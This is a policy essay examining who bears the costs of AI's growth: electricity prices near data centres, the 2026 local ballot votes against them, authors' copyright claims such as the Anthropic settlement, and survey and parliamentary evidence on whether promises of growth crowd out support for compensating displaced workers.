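| Watten and colleagues | Household rates across US states | 2015–2024 | About 0.4% lower for each 10% increase in data-centre capacity |
| Kay and colleagues | Wholesale power prices | 2021–2025 | 2–6% higher nationally, over 10% around northern Virginia |
| PJM's market monitor | Capacity charges | Last four auctions | $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total |
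| Zhou and colleagues | Household costs in Texas | Modelled for 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh higher in the main case |

The most surprising result comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study from EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look better for customers than they are. To avoid this bias, the study uses the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. Data centres are built near fibre-optic cables, which run along the highways, but the 1947 plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once population and economic output are taken into account.

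They calculate that data centres cut the average household's rates by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. That figure uses their estimate for the whole decade, but their separate estimate for 2019–2024 implies a cut of only about 3 per cent. Because the highway plan never changes, the method also relies on comparing different states in the same region, which may differ in other ways. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that real prices generally fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest.

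*Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), simulates the wholesale electricity market hour by hour with and without data centres. It estimates that the extra demand moved $12.6 billion from buyers of electricity to suppliers between 2021 and 2025. About $5.6 billion of that was in competitive markets, where suppliers could keep it. Elsewhere, regulators would normally return such gains to customers. The model leaves out power stations that companies built because they expected data centres, so it may overstate the effect on prices.

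Wholesale prices can be higher while household rates are lower, because household rates also include the fixed costs that a large customer helps to pay. But Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity, and Latitude Media calls this the biggest caveat. In 2025 household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, though storms, wildfires and ageing equipment explain part of the increase.

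The evidence of harm is strongest in PJM. Utility Dive (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 per cent, of the charges from the July 2026 auction to data centres. It also reports that capacity charges due to data centres came to $10.48 per MWh in the first seven months of 2026. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about $9 a month towards these charges if its utility passed on the whole amount.

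Much of this money pays for demand that does not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for ones not yet built. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid to keep power stations ready for demand that never came. High prices are supposed to attract new supply, but *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes delays in new supply to obstacles outside the market.

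Data centres probably did not raise the average American household's electricity rates before 2025, and may have lowered them. They have since raised costs for customers in PJM. A national average does not show those customers' higher costs, just as total employment does not show job losses in a declining trade.

#### What Texas could face

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if all 371 data centres announced in Texas were built by 2030. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more a month in the summer half of the year. Wholesale prices would account for 68 per cent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest.

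This split matters for any promise that data centres will "pay their own way". In the main case, data centres cover about 30 per cent of the cost of the new transmission. If they covered all of it, the household's increase would still be about $11, down from about $16, because wholesale prices would still be higher. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres would cut the increase to about $9. If the cost-sharing rule left data centres out, the increase would be almost $19. These results use one year's weather, and other years give $13 to $23. Developers may also cancel many of the projects.

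### Pledges and special tariffs

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) applies a growth framing to electricity. It presents data centres as part of an American "reindustrialization" and predicts that modernising the grid quickly would lower costs for households. It also commits OpenAI to using less power at peak times. That could reduce the need for new power stations, although under the Texas rule it could also shift transmission costs to other customers.

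In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from price increases. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, and to work with utilities to estimate and cover the centres' effect on power prices. This promise is unusually broad, because a company that pays only for its own connection leaves other customers to pay for any rise in wholesale prices. But customers cannot measure the effect on prices directly. Someone has to model what prices would have been without the data centre, and the Texas results show how much that depends on assumptions.

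Tariffs are easier to enforce than pledges. Oregon now requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff that requires new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This makes other customers less likely to pay for equipment nobody needs. Delaware paused large new connections while it worked out a tariff. In January 2026 the Trump administration and 13 governors urged the grid operator PJM to have technology companies bid for 15-year contracts that would pay for new power stations.

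Some tariffs may already be fair. AEI, a think tank that opposes blaming data centres for high bills, cites a review in which Virginia's legislative auditors found that the state's rates charged data centres appropriately. But the auditors also warned that a typical household could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, because total costs can grow even when they are divided fairly.

### The votes of November 2026

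On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Seventy-seven per cent of voters sided against data centres, and citizens, not officials, had proposed more than half of the measures (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

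Opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so these towns are not a random sample. But Gallup found that about 70 per cent of Americans oppose having a data centre nearby. Local votes can also stop planned projects. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86 to 14 per cent when at least one data centre was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

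#### Is the hostility really about electricity?

Amodei thinks AI companies should cover any electricity price increases they cause, but he regards hostility to data centres as largely a "symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, covering those increases will not win opponents over.

Some of the evidence fits his view. Data centres were a prominent issue in Texas, where Kay and colleagues estimate that they had added less than $1 per MWh to wholesale prices. A local ban also does little to keep down a town's own electricity bills. If Joliet, Illinois, turns away a data centre and the developer builds it elsewhere in PJM, Joliet's residents still pay the higher capacity price. And voters mentioned AI's effect on the economy as well as energy bills and land use, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

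But opponents also have specific complaints that don't depend on AI replacing workers. Mahoney quotes a Florida organiser who says that almost everyone he visits brings up utility bills and data centres. Residents of Memphis have fought air pollution from xAI's data centre there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes anger in Texas at a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state about $3.3 billion. A community organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the same officials closing schools for lack of money and giving billions to data centres.

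Nobody has measured how much each motive contributes. Researchers could ask residents whether they would accept a data centre, after telling a randomly chosen half that the company had guaranteed their bills, water supply and air quality. If the guarantee barely changed their answers, Amodei's explanation would look much stronger.

### Why authors want payment for training

Developers train a language model to predict the words in an enormous collection of text, which they must first copy. Suppose a travel writer earns $20,000 a year in royalties. A developer copies her guidebooks and thousands of others, and a quarter of her readers start asking a chatbot instead. She loses $5,000 a year, while the developer gains subscriptions. Readers also benefit, because they get advice more cheaply.

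She has also lost any fee the developer might have paid for permission. A market for such permission exists. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors half of a $5,000 fee per book for letting Microsoft train on their work for three years.

Paying a guidebook author for copying her books is different from compensating her for lost sales. If the developer had left out her books and used everyone else's, the chatbot would be almost as good and she would lose nearly as many readers. The developer would therefore offer her little if it bargained with her alone, even though it could not do without the guidebooks as a whole. Authors are in a much stronger position when they bargain or sue as a group.

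#### The Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued on behalf of many others. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought legally but could not build a library from pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). He compared training a model to teaching children to write, and reasoned that copyright law does not protect authors from the competition that results from either.

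US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone infringes deliberately, so Anthropic could have owed between $375 million and $75 billion for about 500,000 books. It settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees. Authors often split that payment with their publishers. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

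This is the largest copyright recovery in American history, but it equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It also covers much less than the headlines might suggest:

- It pays for downloading and keeping pirated copies, not for training as such. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and scanned them. Authors receive no royalty on a second-hand sale.
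- It covers past conduct only and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over text that Claude produces.
- It leaves out most of the more than seven million pirated copies that Alsup counted. Some were duplicates, and others were of books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time.
- It binds no other company. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that it sets no precedent for the industry.

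#### What other judges have decided

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case because the authors suing it had given him too little evidence of harm. But unlike Alsup, he thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works. He also rejected the argument that paying authors would stop the technology, writing that if companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, they would find a way to pay.

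European courts have since reached different results on different facts. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes image generators. Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an illegal copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and could reproduce them.

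#### Growth against consent in Britain

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Ministers wanted to attract AI investment and argued that legal uncertainty was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries. A government-commissioned plan published the next month cited an estimate that AI could eventually be worth £47 billion a year to Britain.

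Authors and musicians objected that they would bear the burden of opting out, and that they could not enforce their wishes without knowing what developers had copied. More than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose the works they used, but the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the requirement each time. The law passed in June 2025 required ministers only to publish a report and an economic assessment.

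Of the people who answered the government's online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case and 3 per cent supported the opt-out plan. The respondents mostly had a stake in the outcome and were not a sample of the public. When ministers published their report in March 2026, they no longer backed the opt-out or any other option.

Promises of growth therefore put authors' consent at risk but did not prevent debate about it. Authors stopped a change they opposed, but they did not win payment or disclosure. Stopping the change may protect them less than it seems, because a developer can train a model in another country and sell it in Britain, as the Getty case shows.

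### Why have these groups done better than displaced workers?

| | Electricity | Copyright | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone identify the losers? | Yes, as customers of a particular grid, but the size of the loss depends on a model | Yes for copied books, but rarely for lost sales | Sometimes for layoffs, but rarely for people never hired |
| Can anyone identify who should pay? | Yes, the data centres, although power companies receive much of the money | Yes, once a court makes the developer reveal what it copied | Often unclear: the employer, the AI supplier or customers |
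| Do the losers have a legal claim? | Yes, they can challenge unfair rates before a regulator | Yes for pirated copies; disputed for training | Usually not in the United States |
| Can the losers block the project? | Often, through local votes and planning rules | Rarely, though British authors helped stall a change in the law | Rarely, unless they have a strong union |

The outcomes in the three cases may have differed because people are paid or protected when they have a legal claim or can stop a project, and both are easier when the losers and the payer have been identified. Companies and governments promised growth in all three cases, so the promises alone cannot explain the difference, though they may still have reduced what each group received.

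Comparisons within each dispute offer some support. Anthropic copied registered and unregistered books in the same way, but only owners of registered books could claim under the settlement. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in 2024 and then won a contract that bars fully automated equipment. Unions had similar leverage over Kennedy's tariff cuts in 1962.

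This is only a hypothesis, based on a few well-known cases. Cost could explain the same pattern, since $1.5 billion is tiny compared with replacing the income of millions of workers. Visibility could too, because almost every voter gets an electricity bill. If Congress passes Casar's or Wyden's bill, displaced workers will have won help without a legal claim or the power to stop companies from using AI, which would count against the hypothesis.

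## Do claims about growth push the question of costs aside?

Authors and electricity customers pressed their claims while companies and governments were promising growth, so such promises do not silence everyone. The promises might still make people less concerned about displaced workers, keep those workers off governments' agendas, or help politicians delay paying them. Researchers have run experiments on the first effect, but the evidence on the other two is mostly indirect.

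### What people say after hearing about the gains

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to testing a growth framing. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read nothing about AI policy, and the rest read one of three statements by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and gave two arguments, which an AI model sorted by theme.

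The table shows how each group differed from people who had read no statement, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The optimistic statement slightly reduced support for political intervention, as the crowding-out claim predicts. Among people who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The drop in support was clear only in the United States, where it reached 5.7 points. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 people about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their views on policy.

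Support for redistribution, including higher unemployment benefits and a universal income, rose slightly after every statement. The petition results also fit the crowding-out claim poorly, because the balanced statement described the losses and still discouraged people from signing about as much as the optimistic one did. But the optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the petition to protect workers, while the balanced one mainly reduced support for the petition to promote AI.

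Even this experiment does not isolate the effect of a growth framing. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs as well as higher output, so it may have changed how many job losses people expected. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell all participants that 5 per cent of workers will lose their jobs, and tell a randomly chosen half that national income will also rise by a fifth. If that half wanted to spend less on displaced workers than the other half did, the promise of growth would be the cause.

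Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested how people respond to hearing about gains alongside losses. In March 2022 they asked roughly 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to judge a manufacturer introducing labour-saving technology. One version of the story mentioned only losses and quoted an employee who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs. Another said production costs would fall, prices might fall too, and "while some jobs will be gained, others will be lost".

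Reading about the gains from automation as well as the costs made it seem fairer to people, but did not make them noticeably less willing to help the workers. Those who read about both sides gave the firm's decision an average of 3.68 for fairness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.23 among those who read only about the costs. Yet the two groups did not differ in their support for any of eight policies, including social spending, a basic income, retraining and a tax on automation. The margins of error in the appendix by Magistro and colleagues are consistent with a fall in support of at most about 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

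Vague descriptions of gains were also more persuasive than specific ones. Another group, which saw tables of figures, rated the decision at 3.37. On average, the tables showed prices falling by 21 per cent, the firm adding 67 skilled jobs and cutting 100 low-skilled ones, and the remaining low-skilled workers losing a quarter of their pay. Magistro and colleagues think people who read the vague version had imagined a better trade-off. The introduction to the tables also stated that low-skilled workers would lose, which may have reduced support, although people reacted about as strongly to the number of skilled jobs as to the number of low-skilled ones. If vagueness explains the difference, a company that says only that AI will make society richer may win more goodwill than one that publishes its estimates.

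### Thinking about the losers does not always mean wanting to pay them

In most other experiments, participants learn about the costs of automation rather than its gains. These experiments are still relevant, because if people would not support compensating the losers anyway, distracting them from the losers makes little difference to compensation.

In three experiments for the paper *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang found that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) or change their views on immigration and trade (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019). Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that people who were worried about technology wanted to slow it down but showed little extra demand for compensation.

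Other results are less discouraging for supporters of compensation. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that telling American workers about the risk to jobs did change their preferences on taxes and transfers. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) reduced Americans' and Germans' worries by giving them research findings about automation's likely effects on jobs, but whether participants then wanted more or less government action depended on their prior beliefs.

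A sense of unfairness seems to raise support for redistribution more than fear does. In a British experiment, Jeffrey (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that people who felt more vulnerable to automation did not become more supportive of redistribution, and sometimes became less supportive. Support for several redistributive policies rose when they also read an argument that the inequality was unfair. That argument said the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*. Growth framings could therefore weaken support for compensation by making the outcome seem fair, even among people who know that some workers will lose. But the experiment by Magistro and colleagues is evidence against this, because participants thought automation was fairer and still wanted just as much help for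 workers.

People can like AI and still want redistribution. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who did came away with a better opinion of the technology and more support for progressive social policies. Trying a chatbot is different from hearing a speech about growth, but the result contradicts the idea that enthusiasm for AI must weaken support for the people who lose out from it.

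Companies may even have a reason to talk about sharing the gains from automation. Armstrong, Chen and Cuellar (2024), in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. The prospect of a financial reward improved workers' opinion of automation, while the prospect of more say over how employers used it had no significant effect. This gives firms an incentive to share the gains, but a promise to share can also win support before workers are paid.

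### Is one person's gain another's loss?

People differ in how readily they believe that wealth can grow for everyone. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 20,400 US residents how far they agreed with four statements. One was that if one income group becomes wealthier, "this comes at the expense of other groups". The others were about ethnic groups, trade between countries, and people with and without American citizenship. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single measure of zero-sum thinking.

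People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support taxing the rich, universal health care and affirmative action, and also more likely to want tighter limits on immigration. This held within both parties, and after the researchers accounted for other beliefs, such as whether success comes from luck or hard work. If a growth framing made people think in less zero-sum terms, it might reduce their support for redistribution. But this is a correlation between lasting attitudes, and one essay about AI may do little to change them.

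The survey questions also don't fully distinguish zero-sum thinking from the belief that a positive-sum change can have losers. Someone who expects AI to enrich the country while ruining translators holds the second belief, but she could reasonably agree that one group's gains come at another's expense and so be classed as a zero-sum thinker.

Growth itself may have more influence than talk about it. Using another survey that covers 72 countries, Chinoy and colleagues found that people whose countries grew faster during their first 20 years tend to think in less zero-sum terms as adults. This could be a problem for a plan to compensate workers once AI has made everyone richer, because voters who grew up with rapid growth may be less inclined to share the gains. The finding does not prove this, since fast growth usually brings other changes.

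### What politicians talk about

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words connected with AI and automation, which left 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out 5,317 that linked the technology to work. For each one, it recorded whether the speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done, allowing up to two answers to each question. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model. Its labels largely matched those of a researcher who coded 538 speeches by hand.

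| What speakers proposed | Share of all proposals | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting AI and investing in it | 55.2% | National investment, help for organisations adopting AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, protection against job loss |
| Training | 20.6% | New skills for employees, training AI specialists |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support, shorter working hours |

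Politicians proposed promoting AI 24 times as often as they proposed compensating possible losers. This is the best evidence for the agenda version of the crowding-out claim, but it overstates the neglect, because politicians also proposed other ways to help these people. Copyright and the protection of creative work, which address costs to authors and artists, made up 36 per cent of the proposals for regulation, and protection against job loss made up another 27 per cent. Retraining employees made up almost half of the proposals for training. Together with compensation, these measures account for about a quarter of all proposals.

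Speakers also discussed the losses, and more than half of what they said about threats concerned lost jobs and insecure incomes. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2026, so interest in workers grew along with interest in AI. But speeches about AI and work were still only about 0.6 per cent of everything said.

The parties mostly describe different sides of AI. Among conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 per cent of the speeches that took a clear view of AI's effect on work presented it as an opportunity and about a third presented it as a threat, so only about one in six did both. Speakers who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted to promote AI, while those who saw a threat leaned towards regulation. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so could ideology. Politicians who dislike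 redistribution may stress growth for that reason, in which case the growth framing is a result of their views and not the reason they give costs less attention.

Governing parties were more optimistic than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. They did not follow the same politicians in and out of office. Doing so would better test whether responsibility for the economy makes politicians stop talking about the people who lose out in it.

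#### Outside parliament

Party leaders often say little about AI. Battiston and colleagues examined the latest election programmes of the main parties in the United States, Germany and Italy, along with their leaders' Facebook posts since 2020. Using word lists for each topic, they found that AI and automation barely featured. Some of the programmes date from before AI became prominent, and the AI and automation category was narrower than the others. Still, the texts lack the many promises about AI's gains that we would expect if growth framings were displacing the question of costs.

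The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 proposed actions. It recommends training people to use AI, paying for quick retraining of workers displaced by AI, and setting up a research centre to study AI's effects on jobs, but it proposes no payment for lost income.

Companies sometimes use national success as an argument against paying a particular group. In its submission to the White House before that plan, OpenAI argued that American developers had to remain free to train on copyrighted works if the country was to keep its lead over China. A growth framing can thus work against people with a claim for payment, though the authors' lawsuits still went ahead.

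#### Voters and officials do not share the emphasis on growth

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. People chose rules designed for safety 12 percentage points more often than rules designed for innovation, and the preference was similar when the rules concerned AI at work. If growth framings had won the public over, people would presumably have put innovation first. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, who probably have more influence over policy than most.

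British opinion also favours making companies pay. In a 2026 King's College London survey, 53 per cent backed a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*. About two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development.

American local officials were worried about jobs well before the executives' warnings of 2025 and 2026. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Forty-eight per cent expected AI to reduce jobs in their communities and 17 per cent expected it to increase them. Seventy-six per cent thought retraining would be beneficial, but 58 per cent rejected a universal basic income. The officials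 had not overlooked the losses, though many opposed one way of paying for them.

### From proposals to laws

It is hard to test whether claims about growth from AI postpone the question of costs, because most promises to compensate the losers later have no date or condition attached. The clearest precedent is still Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lost their jobs to trade, because much of the promised help did not arrive even though the economy grew.

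Many AI bills have failed, and those that passed have mostly concerned subjects other than who bears the costs. Hatz and colleagues report that American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14, or 7 per cent. The new laws dealt with matters such as police use of AI, privacy and deepfakes in political advertising. In 2025, states enacted about 100 AI measures, by the National Conference of State Legislatures' count. The low success rate in 2023 is weak evidence of crowding out, because most bills on any subject fail. Stronger evidence is that legislators agreed on deepfakes while every federal proposal to compensate workers displaced by AI was still pending in December 2026.

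Campaign spending is further evidence of what AI companies and their owners care about. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It backs candidates who favour light, nationwide AI rules over separate state laws. By comparison, OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 each alongside its proposals on wealth funds and unemployment benefits. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because Brockman gave his own money and the other donors have different interests. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

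This money can have an effect without persuading voters that AI will make them rich. In an early campaign, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Its advertisements criticised his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. If such a campaign succeeds, it does so by putting political pressure on legislators, and it depends little on the public's view of AI.

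Appeals to growth have also failed in Congress. In 2025, supporters of a ban on enforcing state AI laws argued that differing state rules would slow innovation and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the argument still influenced what the government did.

The strongest evidence that claims about growth don't push costs aside comes from 2026. Executives who expected enormous growth also talked about job losses and proposed taxes, and in November local voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they voted on them. Costs can clearly get public attention even when promises about AI are multiplying, but no comparable vote has yet won anything for displaced workers.

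### Other reasons for doing little

Governments have several reasons to hold back on compensation that are unrelated to growth framings. The most convincing is uncertainty. Economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has affected, and politicians struggle to design payments for people nobody can identify. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the losers may not yet be numerous or settled enough to form a political group. More than half of the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

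Uncertainty also fits the international pattern. Compensation was a marginal subject in almost all of the 33 parliaments, regardless of electoral system or governing party. If uncertainty is the main explanation, politicians should talk about compensation more as the losses become clearer, even if companies keep promising growth.

Partisan deadlock explains less, because countries with less divided politics rarely discuss compensation either. Some of them may not need to, since a parliament with a generous unemployment system can protect workers without mentioning AI. A Danish worker who loses her job to AI, for example, can claim the same benefits as anyone else who is unemployed. Deadlock is still a serious obstacle in Washington, where the number of AI bills roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023 without producing a comprehensive law. Democratic and Republican local officials had similar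 expectations of AI's effects but disagreed about remedies, so better information about the losses might not bring the parties together.

Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to promote AI and avoid anything that might slow it down. This rivalry is a better argument against restrictions than against compensation, since a government can pay displaced workers without limiting what developers build. It would also be an argument against a heavy tax on AI companies if the tax drove investment abroad. The rivalry is hard to separate from a growth framing because politicians usually present national strength and wealth as the same goal.

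Many people who want help for workers may not trust the government to provide it. In September 2025, only 17 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. Distrust could explain why voters in surveys support taxing AI companies but don't demand a large new programme. It could also make deferral worse, because people who don't believe a promise have little reason to check whether the government has kept it.

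### Does talk of compensation hide another choice?

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued in February 2026 that treating job replacement as inevitable hides a choice about what AI is built to do. People debating compensation usually take the technology as given and ask who should pay for the damage. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want more attention to whether developers could build AI that does less damage.

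The translation companies described earlier earned 50 more after adopting software, while their translators earned 20 less. Suppose the companies could instead buy software that helps translators check legal and medical terms and so take on specialised work they could not do before. If this raised the owners' income by 20 and the translators' by 10, the total gain would again be 30, and nobody would need compensation. The owners would still choose the first product, because it earns them 30 more.

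In 2023, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggested ways to change such choices. Governments could tax hiring and purchases of machines and software more equally, and fund research into AI that complements people. This approach has a practical advantage over compensation because officials would not have to prove who lost a job to AI. It may also be closer to what worried people want, since Gallego and colleagues found that they would rather slow technology down than receive payments.

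In the American payroll data, falling youth employment was linked to handing tasks over to AI but not to getting help with them, which supports the idea that how AI is used matters. But the same model can do both, so an employer may replace a worker with a model that its developer designed to assist her. If Amodei is right that AI companies soon close the gaps in what their models can do, a tool that now complements a worker may replace her within a year.

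National strategies have encouraged the belief that there are few choices to make about AI. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied early AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and as something society must adapt to. On this view, a growth framing can hide who loses and also make one way of producing the gains look like the only way. Warnings of unavoidable mass unemployment can also make it seem that there is no alternative.

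### The case for emphasising growth

Defenders of growth framings think that overlooking costs is less dangerous than assuming every gain for an AI company is a loss for someone else. People who assume this may block technology that would help the poor most. A family that can't afford a lawyer or a private tutor has more to gain from a cheap substitute than a family that already employs both. Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

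Two historical cases support this argument. Almost 800 million people in China have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s, mostly through growth, even though inequality increased. Britain repealed the Corn Laws without first compensating every landowner. If reformers must first agree on payment for everyone who loses, opponents can use that requirement to delay a change for years, and the people who would have gained go without the benefits in the meantime.

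Zero-sum beliefs can also hurt people who have little. In the survey by Chinoy and colleagues, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more likely to support redistribution but also more likely to oppose immigration. A campaign that told workers they were losing because others were winning might increase support for both taxing AI companies and keeping out immigrants. Nobody has tested this with messages about AI.

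But people can describe who loses without denying that the total is growing. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who read the balanced statement became more likely to mention job losses and to want politicians to act. They also became slightly more likely to give arguments in favour of markets.
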